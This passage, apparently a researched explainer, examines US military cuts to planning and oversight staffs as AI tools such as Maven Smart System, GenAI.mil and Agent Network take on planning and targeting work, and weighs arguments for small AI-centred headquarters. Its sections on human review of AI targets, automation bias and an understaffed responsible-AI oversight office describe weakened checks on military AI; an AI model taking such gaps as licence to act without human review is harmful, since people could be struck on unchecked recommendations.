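# Cutting military planning staffs on the expectation that AI will do their work

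## What a headquarters staff does and what AI tools now do for it

A headquarters staff is the group of officers, soldiers and civilians who gather information, prepare plans and coordinate units for a military commander. Armed forces are now reducing these staffs, and some of the specialist teams that review plans and strikes, while they bring in AI planning support. This software produces or ranks estimates, plans or targets for humans to approve. Some reformers believe it makes large staffs unnecessary, while others believe the cuts remove the people who could tell when the software is wrong.

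Both sides are arguing about desk work that few outsiders see. The US military is a good example because it publishes its staff manuals and has deployed its AI tools across whole services.

### Commanders and their staffs

No commander can take in everything that bears on a decision, including intelligence that changes by the hour, the state of friendly units, terrain and fuel supplies. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, armies deal with this by giving each section of a staff one part of the problem and having it pass judgments upward.

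Staff sections are numbered. Personnel is 1, intelligence 2, operations 3 and logistics 4, and the US Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* gives those four as standard at every level. A letter in front shows the kind of headquarters: S for a battalion or brigade, G for a division or corps, and J for a joint headquarters, which combines several services. So the S2 is a battalion's intelligence section and the J4 is a joint command's logistics section. The numbering above 4 varies. *The General Staff System*, from the historians of the US Army's special operations forces (ARSOF History), lists 5 as civil-military operations and 6 as signals, while joint headquarters generally use 5 for plans. A battalion has no separate plans section, and its operations officers do the planning.

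Staff officers advise and assist a commander but do not command, although the commander can authorise them to issue orders in his name. According to Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), the chief of staff is responsible for directing staff tasks, coordinating the sections and getting prompt answers from them. This job grows as a headquarters adds specialties such as cyber or space, because each one brings expertise but also another section whose work all the others have to reconcile with their own.

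### Three American tools

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software. Palantir, a data-integration company, builds it. The system developed from Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. It combines drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and written reports on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months.

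Maven spread further during 2026. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that a licence agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command. Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of compiling them by hand. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting. In late November the Coast Guard added Maven to its modernisation plan, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

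In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok model on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). These models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, not classified data, and officials say ChatGPT Mil is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A senior official said in September that the portal had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

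Agent Network is the newest and least proven of the three. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the project, gives its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The CDAO describes the work as development and experimentation, and the Pentagon promised in its launch statement to test and evaluate the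 system during fielding, so the speed is best read as a design goal for now. The CDAO has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes are unchanged, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### How a staff makes a plan

Planning begins before there is a specific operation to plan, because every staff section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgment of its own field for the commander's use. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 Center for Army Lessons Learned paper by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, uses the Army doctrine definition, under which the estimate should show whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support the operations that come next. The estimate contains facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activity and capabilities,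 civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. A logistics section might record the fuel on hand, assume that a bridge stays open, and conclude that the division can advance for three days but not for five.

The commander needs the staff's conclusion. Villanueva and colleagues compare this to a sum. If the facts are two, four and three, the staff should brief the total, nine, and have the working ready in case anyone wants to check it. They found that staffs often brief the raw figures instead, such as a unit's combat power as a percentage, and commanders leave the meeting without what they need to decide. One likely reason is that staff members, especially junior ones, do not know the context of the operation.

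When a mission arrives from a higher headquarters, the estimates feed a formal process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual whose sequence survives in current practice, lists seven steps:

1. receipt of the mission
2. mission analysis
3. development of courses of action
4. analysis of those courses of action
5. comparison
6. approval
7. production of orders

A course of action is one of several candidate plans, which might differ in where to cross a river, for example. The staff war-games each plan against the enemy's likely moves. All sections then judge the plans by the same criteria, often in a table called a decision matrix. Each section recommends the plan its own field can best support, so the recommendations may differ. The commander chooses a plan, and the staff writes the orders. During this process, the staff also sends warning orders so that subordinate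 units can start to prepare.

A new staff needs time to learn all of this. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook whose stated aim is to reverse poor performance in exercises, compares the process to a weapon that needs a crew, because both require time and training.

AI tools now help with almost every step, but they do the most in the collecting and sorting that staff officers do. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are from memory and probably rounded, but they fit what the Army's lessons-learned analysts saw. Defense officials say Maven now helps process about six million pages of text a day. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army captain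 who leads a task force on generative AI said that one of its agents had cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, though that figure comes from the agent's builders.

AI tools are beginning to help develop courses of action, though the commander still decides how much risk to accept. A former chief technology officer for Maven has said that its language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists recommending courses of action as one of Agent Network's functions. In a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base, software produced courses of action in under a minute, using data the vendor had cleaned and prepared. Experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

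Orders are mostly text, which chatbots draft well. But orders for real operations are usually classified, so staffs can't draft them on GenAI.mil. They have to write them themselves or use tools on classified networks, such as Maven's language features, which have run on Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its national security systems. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against the company were illegal.

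### From finding a target to assessing the strike

A separate targeting cell identifies, checks, ranks and assigns targets for approval. Formal doctrine describes a six-phase cycle, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff traces from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. For targets that turn up during an operation, the Joint Chiefs' manual (2018) has a separate six-step drill: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how targeting worked in the exercises where the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. Soldiers found and identified possible targets, filtered them down to the lawful ones, ranked those, assigned them to units and fired.

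The software has most changed how staffs find and identify targets. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch them, and some footage went unseen. Maven's computer-vision models now scan the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Counting vehicles is largely automatic. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing and confirming the labels.

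To strike lawfully, an attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. Maven helps by outlining friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. But an outline records someone's earlier judgment about a place whose use may have changed, so someone still has to check who is there now.

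Staffs rank targets according to the commander's objectives, and the volume of targets puts pressure on this work. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven until 2026, has said that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Probasco found that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss.

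Next, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets to hit the target, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike before selecting one. Maven then sends the request up the chain of command for approval and lets the user order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to be spread across eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand. After the strike, the sensor feeds show the effects, and analysts examine the damage and store their assessments in Maven.

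The military has used Maven in war as well as in exercises. Defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026. Probasco's best-known finding is that a cell of roughly 20 people in the exercises matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell with more than 2,000 staff.

Officially, a human decides at every stage. The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and Maven's workflow includes approval by the chain of command. Neither arrangement guarantees how much thought goes into each approval.

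### Producing, coordinating and challenging

Staff work comes in three kinds: producing information, coordinating and challenging. Most of the disagreement over cuts is about which of these AI tools can do. Producing information means collecting reports, keeping the map current, updating the estimate, building the slides and drafting a course of action. Coordinating means making these products fit together, so that the artillery does not destroy the bridge the supply trucks need. It also means getting somebody with authority to agree to the result and answer for it. Challenging means asking whether an estimate, a plan or a target is right, and telling the commander when it isn't. This third kind of work is done by a reviewer, a staff member who checks AI output before a commander acts on it.

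The War on the Rocks essay bases its proposal on this division. It would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, largely spare the people who coordinate, and cut least among those with the expertise to challenge. The tools fit this scheme fairly well so far, since Maven and GenAI.mil mostly produce information. They also help with coordination. Everyone on Maven sees the same live map, one of its features routes requests to share intelligence with allies, and Agent Network is supposed to speed up tasks that teams now coordinate by hand. People still do the challenging, and the tools give them more of it to do, because somebody has to check the agents too. An intelligence security official at the Defense Department conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major difficulty, according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give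 US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

Staff posts do not divide neatly by kind of work. A post is an authorised staff position, whether or not anyone fills it, and a single junior post often combines two kinds of work. For example, a lieutenant in an intelligence section may spend her nights plotting reported sightings and updating the enemy part of the estimate. Officially this is production work, and software can do much of it faster. But she is also learning which sources tend to run late, what an ordinary night looks like and how a tidy map can hide a bad assumption. She will need that knowledge ten years later, as a major, to question a polished estimate.

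Officers may learn to challenge staff work by first producing it themselves. This is an inference about how officers learn, but there is good reason to take it seriously. The essay points out that reviewing a finished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one from scratch. People also tend to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own reasoning, a habit known as automation bias, and a reviewer who has never built an estimate has less experience to draw on when questioning that output.

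Formal schooling could cover some of the gap. The Army plans to add Maven to the core course for mid-career officers at its Command and General Staff College, and is developing a standard eight-hour course for the soldiers who will operate it (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

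## Which staff cuts have been made and which of them rest on AI

Since early 2025, the US Defense Department has lost about a tenth of its civilian workforce and ordered deep cuts at several headquarters and specialist offices. Officials gave AI as a reason for only one of the main cuts, at a technical library. The Army's leaders ordered smaller headquarters and new AI tools in the same plan, but they did not claim that the tools would do the work of the eliminated posts.

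The table sorts the staff cuts by the reasons officials gave, because a plan that includes both cuts and AI does not necessarily base the cuts on AI. All of these cuts are American, and other armed forces may have reduced their staffs for different reasons.

| Cut | Size | Place of AI in the official reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Technical Information Center, August 2025 | 154 employees to 40 posts | Named, along with duplication and cost |
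| Army headquarters and merged commands, from May 2025 | About 2,000 posts | Ordered alongside the cut |
| Defense civilian workforce, 2025 | 78,375 employees | No stated link, though the Air Force listed automation as one way to cover lost work |
| Weapons-testing office, from May 2025 | 126 posts to 30 | No stated link |
| Joint Staff civilians, fiscal 2025 | 138 full-time equivalents | No stated link, and officials deny that it was a real cut |
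| Responsible-AI office, February 2026 | 7 of 10 posts vacant | No stated link |
| Generals and admirals, planned in September 2026 | 20 per cent of posts | Not established |

### The library cut under an "AI-first" memo

The Defense Technical Information Center keeps the Pentagon's main collection of research and engineering information. In August 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered its civilian workforce cut to 40 posts. He called this a "rationalization and AI-first digital transformation", according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration shrinks Defense Technical Information Center staff from 154 to 40*.

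Sources differ on the centre's size before the cut. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 154 employees, which makes the reduction 74 per cent. *Civilian Workforce* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, implies a higher figure. It lists the centre's loss of one full-time equivalent (one person's full-time work for a year) in fiscal 2023 as 0.5 per cent of the workforce, so the centre must have budgeted for about 200 full-time equivalents the year before.

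The figures differ because one is a budget for 2022 and the other is a count of people three years later, during a hiring freeze. Vacancies and earlier departures probably explain most of the gap. 154 is the better starting point for measuring the August cut.

Michael's case for AI was also narrower than the phrase "AI-first" suggests. He wrote that the centre's organisation and its old information platform were not suited to "take advantage of Artificial Intelligence". In the passages DefenseScoop quoted, he did not claim that software could do the work of the 114 people who would go. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, instead said that the centre duplicated work done elsewhere and should return to running a library. Both men expected to save $25 million a year. Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell DefenseScoop which posts would go or how the centre would use AI.

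So even in the clearest case, the idea that AI will absorb the work is partly an inference. And the people who lost their jobs there did not plan operations or check targets.

### The Army's smaller headquarters

The Army's reorganisation affects the staffs that plan operations much more directly. On 30 April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Army to have AI-driven command and control at its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. A corps commands several divisions, and a theatre headquarters is responsible for a whole region. *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* (Collins, 2025) reports that in the same directive Hegseth also ordered the Army to shrink, merge or close headquarters it did not need.

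The next day the Army's two top leaders launched the Army Transformation Initiative. In *Letter to the Force*, Driscoll and George (2025) announced that they were eliminating 1,000 staff posts at Headquarters, Department of the Army, the Pentagon staff that runs the service. They listed the cut under force structure and explained that the Army needed soldiers in combat units. "Every role must sharpen the spear or be cut away", they wrote. They listed AI separately, under warfighting capabilities, as a way to speed up decisions. They came closest to connecting the two in a closing sentence, which says that new technology and lower overhead both help to make the Army leaner.

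The Army also planned to cut 2,000 or more posts through mergers, counting soldiers and civilians, according to internal documents described in Military.com's *Here Are All the Big Cuts and Changes Coming to the Army*. Merging its training command with its futures command, which designed new forces and equipment, would cut about 400 posts, and merging three headquarters into Western Hemisphere Command would cut another 339. The first merger took place on 1 October 2025 and the second on 5 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026).

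General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, explained the cuts at a think-tank event in July 2025. He said the Army had reviewed every headquarters and that "our staffs were oversized". He also said its buying power was falling each year while technology and threats changed faster, and its leaders wanted to pay for big changes without cutting combat units. *Mingus discusses Landpower, simulations, next-gen tech for Army modernization* (Collins, 2025) reported that up to $48 billion would go into a new command-and-control system over five or six years. The system is meant to replace 17 or 18 older ones that could not work together.

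Mingus described a link through the budget, in which smaller staffs help pay for software. He did not argue that the software makes the staffs unnecessary. If the staffs were already too big, the Army could have cut them without buying any AI.

Cutting staff posts can't have paid for much of the new system either. If each post cost an illustrative $250,000 a year, cutting 2,000 of them would save $500 million a year, or $2.5 billion over five years, about 5 per cent of $48 billion. Most of the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as the vehicles and aircraft the Army stopped buying. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Army has not published a consolidated account that would settle the question.

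Members of Congress complained that the Army had not shown them its reasoning. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, liked the broad outline but told Army leaders in June 2025, "we need to see your homework". The House Appropriations Committee wrote that the Army had not supplied full budget details or assessments of the risks. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking whether the Army would check whether merging headquarters had improved staffing and planning.

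That month Hegseth said he would take another look at parts of the initiative, but he was answering a question about helicopters. Nobody has announced a review of the headquarters cuts. The Army asked for 18,300 more soldiers in its fiscal 2027 budget request, mostly for air defence, artillery, cyber and counter-drone units. This fits the reason Driscoll and George gave, since the Army is trying to grow its fighting units while it shrinks its headquarters.

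Army headquarters that have lost staff and gained AI software will probably come to depend on the software, whatever the Army's reasons for the cuts.

### The loss of 78,000 civilians

The department had 793,155 civilian employees on 1 January 2025 and 714,780 a year later, a fall of 9.9 per cent. These employees included doctors, accountants and mechanics as well as headquarters staff, so the fall does not show how many planners were lost. The original target was to cut 5 to 8 per cent, which MeriTalk linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* that Hegseth's stated aim was to "streamline the Federal workforce" and make government more efficient and responsive.

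The cuts are unlikely to have been based on AI, because most of the reduction came from people who chose to leave and jobs that stayed empty. GAO counted 46,229 employees who left under two deferred resignation programmes, which paid them to stay at home until they resigned or retired. Another 6,650 took early retirement. Under the hiring freeze, the department hired about 59,500 fewer people than in a normal year. It dismissed about 1,573 employees during their probationary periods, slightly fewer than in a usual year.

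The department asked for volunteers, then let its organisations request exemptions for people they could not spare. If it had been handing work to AI, it would presumably have started with the jobs that software can do. Some of the rules took even less account of the work. Navy guidance for the first resignation programme required one post to be cut for every applicant, including those whose requests the Navy had refused.

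Under Air Force guidance, organisations could request extra exemptions from the second resignation programme only if they could not keep the work going by moving the role to someone else, dropping non-essential work, or using automation. This is the closest the civilian cuts come to being based on AI, though automation can mean much simpler software.

GAO found one organisation with a figure for what automation had saved. Officials at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, said automating personnel processes had reduced manual tasks by 30 per cent. Those tasks were human-resources paperwork, which is very different work from judging a plan of attack.

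### The analysis that the law requires

If officials did expect AI to take over the work, there is an obvious place to look for the reasoning. Since fiscal 2021, federal law has barred the defense secretary from reducing the budgeted civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. The analysis has to cover seven things:

- workload
- military force structure
- lethality
- readiness
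- operational effectiveness
- stress on the military force
- full costs

A claim that software will absorb a section's work belongs under workload, and the analysis could then show whether anyone had tested it.

GAO looked for these analyses at 14 organisations that had budgeted for cuts between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Eleven said they had done the analysis, but only the Missile Defense Agency could document all seven parts, and only five of the 14 had any documentation on workload. Air Force officials said their analysis was done in many offices, partly over email, and produced no formal document. The department had never explained when the analysis was necessary or what the seven terms meant, so some of the missing paperwork may reflect poor guidance rather than a failure to do the analysis.

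The record for 2025 was no better. Pentagon officials accepted that the law covered the two resignation programmes, but not the hiring freeze or the dismissals of probationary staff. The National Guard did no such analysis for the second programme because it had not asked for any exemptions. Navy officials believed they had a document covering all seven effects but could not produce it. Officials at several organisations also blamed short deadlines and changing instructions.

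In May 2026 GAO concluded that the department had not fully analysed the effects of the cuts before writing them into its next budget. The department also had no plan to study what it could learn from them. Officials at eight of 12 organisations reported measurable benefits, such as better-organised offices, and officials at nine reported problems, such as lost institutional knowledge. Some officials thought it was too early to judge.

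The Joint Staff is the central military staff in the Pentagon and supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. On paper, it made the largest percentage cut of any defense organisation in fiscal 2025, losing 138 civilian full-time equivalents, or 9.8 per cent. It did no analysis under the law. Its officials told GAO that the change was a transfer or realignment of positions, and that they were also correcting a request for too many positions the year before. They said the number of civilians had gone up.

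GAO reported this explanation without endorsing it. If it is right, the most striking cut to a senior military staff in these figures is an accounting correction. The officials did not mention AI.

Congress has since tightened the rules. The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to define the seven effects and to analyse any cut or realignment of 50 or more civilians outside the normal budget process. The law still covers only civilians, so the Army can remove a soldier's post from a headquarters without this analysis.

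### Offices that test weapons and oversee AI

Other cuts have fallen on oversight staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of new weapons, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The office's staffing later partly recovered.

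In a separate review, GAO found that the loss of staff limits how widely and how closely the office can oversee weapons programmes. A halt in work on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office's staff also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. The office checks weapons rather than the plans or targets that AI proposes, but its losses are an example of the department cutting independent checks, citing efficiency, without saying that AI would do the checking instead.

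The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is supposed to help the rest of the department follow its guidelines on testing, monitoring and overseeing AI. The department authorised 10 posts for it in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to a GAO report of October 2026 cited in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The other seven posts still existed on paper, so this was a failure to fill posts and not a formal cut. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO was told the department was unlikely to fill them.

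GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these gaps may close. A council that the office had set up for sharing advice stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Four organisations said the council could have eased problems they ran into during the pause.

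The responsible-AI office belongs to the CDAO, which leads Agent Network. DefenseScoop reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical employees from the CDAO in 2025. The Pentagon has since accepted GAO's recommendation to address the vacancies in the responsible-AI office, though this does not mean they have been filled.

In late September 2026 Hegseth was also about to announce a 20 per cent cut in posts for generals and admirals, according to *Pentagon chief set to announce additional cuts in senior officer positions* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). The Army had announced a cut in its own general-officer posts in May 2025 to streamline command structures. The new plan may have the same purpose, but there is no good basis for counting it as a cut that rests on AI.

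### Operational headquarters

Among these cuts, there is no documented case of an operational headquarters losing its planning staff or targeting cell for the stated reason that AI would do the work. The closer cases are the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff and Israel's Unit 8200, where specialists were cut as AI came in.

Operational headquarters have still been marked for cuts. The Army documents that Military.com obtained show that merging the headquarters of US Army Japan with a multidomain task force, a unit that combines long-range missiles with cyber and electronic warfare, would cut 170 posts. Similar mergers would cut 10 posts from the 56th Theater Fires Command, which directs long-range artillery and missiles in Europe, and 20 from the 18th Field Artillery Brigade. Such headquarters depend on planners and targeting staff, but the published figures are totals for each merger and don't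 show which jobs would go.

The civilian cuts reached operational commands too. US Space Command asked to exempt 23 positions from the first resignation programme and had to describe the skills and institutional knowledge it would lose. US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, wrote descriptions of about 90 positions but did not always explain what would happen if the person left. GAO found that the regional and functional commands approved a smaller share of resignations than the military services did. Commanders may have been trying to protect experienced staff, although the figures alone can't confirm this.

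The order of events also suggests that the Army did not wait for AI to take over the work. It decided which headquarters to merge, and how many posts to remove, before it had tried its new command-and-control system across a full division. Mingus said in July 2025 that the 4th Infantry Division was only beginning to experiment with the system that summer. The Army planned for Western Hemisphere Command to be fully operational by summer 2026, but Hegseth's deadline for AI-driven command and control was 2027. Some headquarters did already have AI support from Maven.

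## The case for a smaller headquarters built around AI

Some defence researchers come close to claiming that software can do the work of a planning staff, though the officials who ordered the American cuts did not claim this. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that the US military should replace its large headquarters with small teams of officers who direct AI agents. They think the present staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow for a war in which software can combine intelligence and recommend actions within minutes.

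Benjamin Jensen runs the Futures Lab at CSIS and is an Army reserve officer. Matthew Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer, directs agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Defense Department. The report's only direct sponsor was the CDAO, the Pentagon office that leads Agent Network.

In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen argues that headquarters grew because armies added people to handle each new field as war spread to the air, space and information. In his account, each addition helped less than the last and made coordination harder. He expects AI agents to reverse this by taking over routine work such as building slides and updating estimates. The remaining officers could then spend their time playing the enemy's side, varying a plan's assumptions and asking "what if" questions.

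Four arguments support smaller headquarters, and some of them need AI much more than others.

### Coordination grows faster than headcount

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A staff of 10 therefore has 45 pairs of people who might need to agree on something, and a staff of 100 has 4,950, or 110 times as many.

Most of those pairs never need to talk, and staff sections exist partly so that they don't have to. If 100 people work in ten sections of ten, and only the section heads deal with other sections, the number of pairs falls to 495. But then any problem that crosses sections has to wait for the heads to meet. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), long-running missions gave large staffs the time to hold many meetings, boards and working groups. That rigid schedule does not suit large-scale combat, when a commander may need to decide at any hour.

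A commander can cancel meetings or merge sections without AI. In the 1970s the *Command Post Program Study*, an Army survey of commanders, concluded that battalions would be better run if they merged their operations and intelligence functions.

AI matters when the work people did in those meetings still has to be done. Estimates of how much of that work software can take over should rest on measured productivity gains. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that AI agents without a common command logic can pull a force in different directions, and that small staffs will need deeper expertise to prevent this.

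### People and money for combat units

Army leaders used this argument for their own cuts in 2025, and it holds without AI as long as the headquarters was too big. If it was the right size, somebody or something has to take over the work of the staff who were cut.

The Army's planned mergers would add at most a modest number of soldiers to combat units. Even if soldiers held all of the roughly 2,000 posts involved, and all of those soldiers moved to combat units, they would meet only about 11 per cent of the Army's request for 18,300 extra soldiers.

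### An opponent who decides faster

If one headquarters needs 48 hours to turn a report of enemy movement into orders and its opponent needs six, the opponent can make eight decisions in the time the first makes one. By the time the slower headquarters issues its orders, the situation they address may no longer exist.

In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) put the traditional Western decision cycle at 24 to 72 hours. They expect AI agents to produce options in seconds and believe the first side to adopt them will have an overwhelming advantage. Speed would matter most against China, which would probably have more forces close to the fighting. A smaller American force could still hold the initiative if it kept finding workable options.

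This argument depends on AI more than the others do, and it has the least evidence. Jensen and colleagues give no example of an enemy staff that works at such speed, and the CSIS report describes China's own command structure as rigidly hierarchical, though China could change that. Two of the article's three authors were Scale AI executives and disclosed their commercial interest.

Even if AI does speed up planning, that alone is not a reason to shrink the staff, because a large staff with the same software would also get faster. Cutting people helps only if they are what slows decisions down. This is plausible where many people have to approve a plan, but the commander can also cause delays. *Ares & Athena #27*, a 2024 collection from CHACR, a British Army research centre, points out that hesitant commanders may put off a decision if they think better information is coming.

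At an experiment in California in July 2026, the US Army's vice chief of staff said the service was testing its new command-and-control system for "decision speed at the operational level, at scale", according to the Army's *Army leaders*.

### Large command posts are easy to find

Over eight months in 2022, Ukrainian forces struck Russian headquarters and their subordinate units 22 times around Chornobaivka, a village with an airfield outside Kherson. In *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, Beagle, Slider and Arrol (2023), all serving US Army officers at the time, think this could happen to Americans. They accept that Russian incompetence played a part, but American command posts have the same tents, antennas and dozens of generators and vehicles, which sensors can easily detect. They propose replacing each staff tent with a group of three or four armoured vehicles and spreading these groups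 widely across the battlefield.

The Army is already moving this way. A doctrine note published in 2026 explains how to replace a single static headquarters with a network of smaller posts, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*, reporting from an exercise in Colorado in May 2026, says the note describes using the old kind of headquarters against a modern enemy as "suicidal". A year earlier, the 4th Infantry Division had fought from three large command posts. In Colorado, its planners worked miles apart and talked by chat and video. The division's commander said it had used large posts mainly because the satellite dishes were there, and it no longer needed those.

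So the change depended on better communications, and the case for it is older than modern AI. The 1970s survey also aimed to cut the number of people in command posts and make the posts smaller, more mobile and harder to detect.

Critics object that a small staff is brittle. If a team of 12 has one logistics officer, a single casualty can leave it with nobody who understands supply. It also has fewer people to work through the night, and Beagle and colleagues list higher endurance among the benefits of having more people. Supporters of small headquarters reply that the big, static ones will be destroyed first, and that a large staff's spare people are no use as a reserve if they all work in the same tent.

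This reply is right that large command posts would not last, and Lynch (2026) agrees in *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts*. He suggests that a capable enemy would hold off striking one only until its leaders were inside. But Lynch, a former soldier who now works for a defence startup, does not think small posts are safe either. Near the front in Ukraine, even a single truck is likely to be seen, and attack drones can hit it while it moves. Keeping most of the staff in another country still leaves the commander and a few vehicles exposed. He would rather hide command posts in civilian buildings or underground.

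The Colorado exercise was not a hard test of small command posts. One officer said his took about 30 minutes to set up or take down. Lynch told DefenseScoop that this was of little help against drones that strike seconds after finding a target. The reporter saw one drone in two days, and none of the dozen or so units he visited said they had their own counter-drone equipment.

The reply also conflates spreading a staff out with cutting it. If a division's 60 planners share one post, one strike could kill them all. If they work in six posts of ten, the same strike kills ten and leaves 50. But if the division cuts its planners to ten and puts them in one post, a single strike could again end its planning. Survival depends on having several posts and people who can take over from one another, which may require more staff overall.

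The argument therefore supports dispersing the staffs that go to war, but it gives little reason to reduce their total numbers. It is even less relevant to the 1,000 positions the Army cut at the Pentagon. AI could help each small command post do more, but only while the posts can communicate with each other. Beagle and his co-authors concede that their design would make assured communications even more critical.

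### Three designs for an AI-enabled staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three designs for a small staff built around AI agents. Each draws on a different sociologist's work, and the three designs differ mainly in which tasks they leave to people.

The Networked Staff is the design closest to today's headquarters. It keeps the familiar functions, such as intelligence, artillery and supply, but each has only a small team and its own agent. The intelligence team works with its agent to predict what the enemy might do. The artillery agent receives that prediction directly, picks areas to target and checks them against the available ammunition. People review what the agents produce before it reaches the commander. It draws on Bruno Latour, who studied how people and objects together produce knowledge. Its weak point is the links between agents, which an enemy could jam or feed with false data.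 Human review could also slow the staff down.

The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Clusters of agents, which the authors call "netdoms", each run a complete planning process in seconds, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the results. One cluster might plan to defend an area and wear the enemy down, while another plans to strike first and disrupt the attack. The idea comes from Harrison White's theory of social networks. The design depends heavily on the switcher, who has to know enough about war to ask the right questions. There would be few such people, and the authors expect China to target them with blackmail or assassination, possibly before a war begins.

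The Adaptive Staff is between the other two in size. A small team tells a planning agent what it wants, such as a defence along a ridge and a river. Operations agents check the draft plan against the readiness of units, their supplies and the enemy's likely routes, and send corrections back. The team adjusts its instructions as the plan changes. This creates two feedback loops, one between people and agents and one among the agents. Andrew Abbott's work on how organisations change over time inspired the design. The authors warn that agents waiting for updates could cause delays, and that commanders might struggle to trace where a recommendation came from.

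### How the researchers compared them

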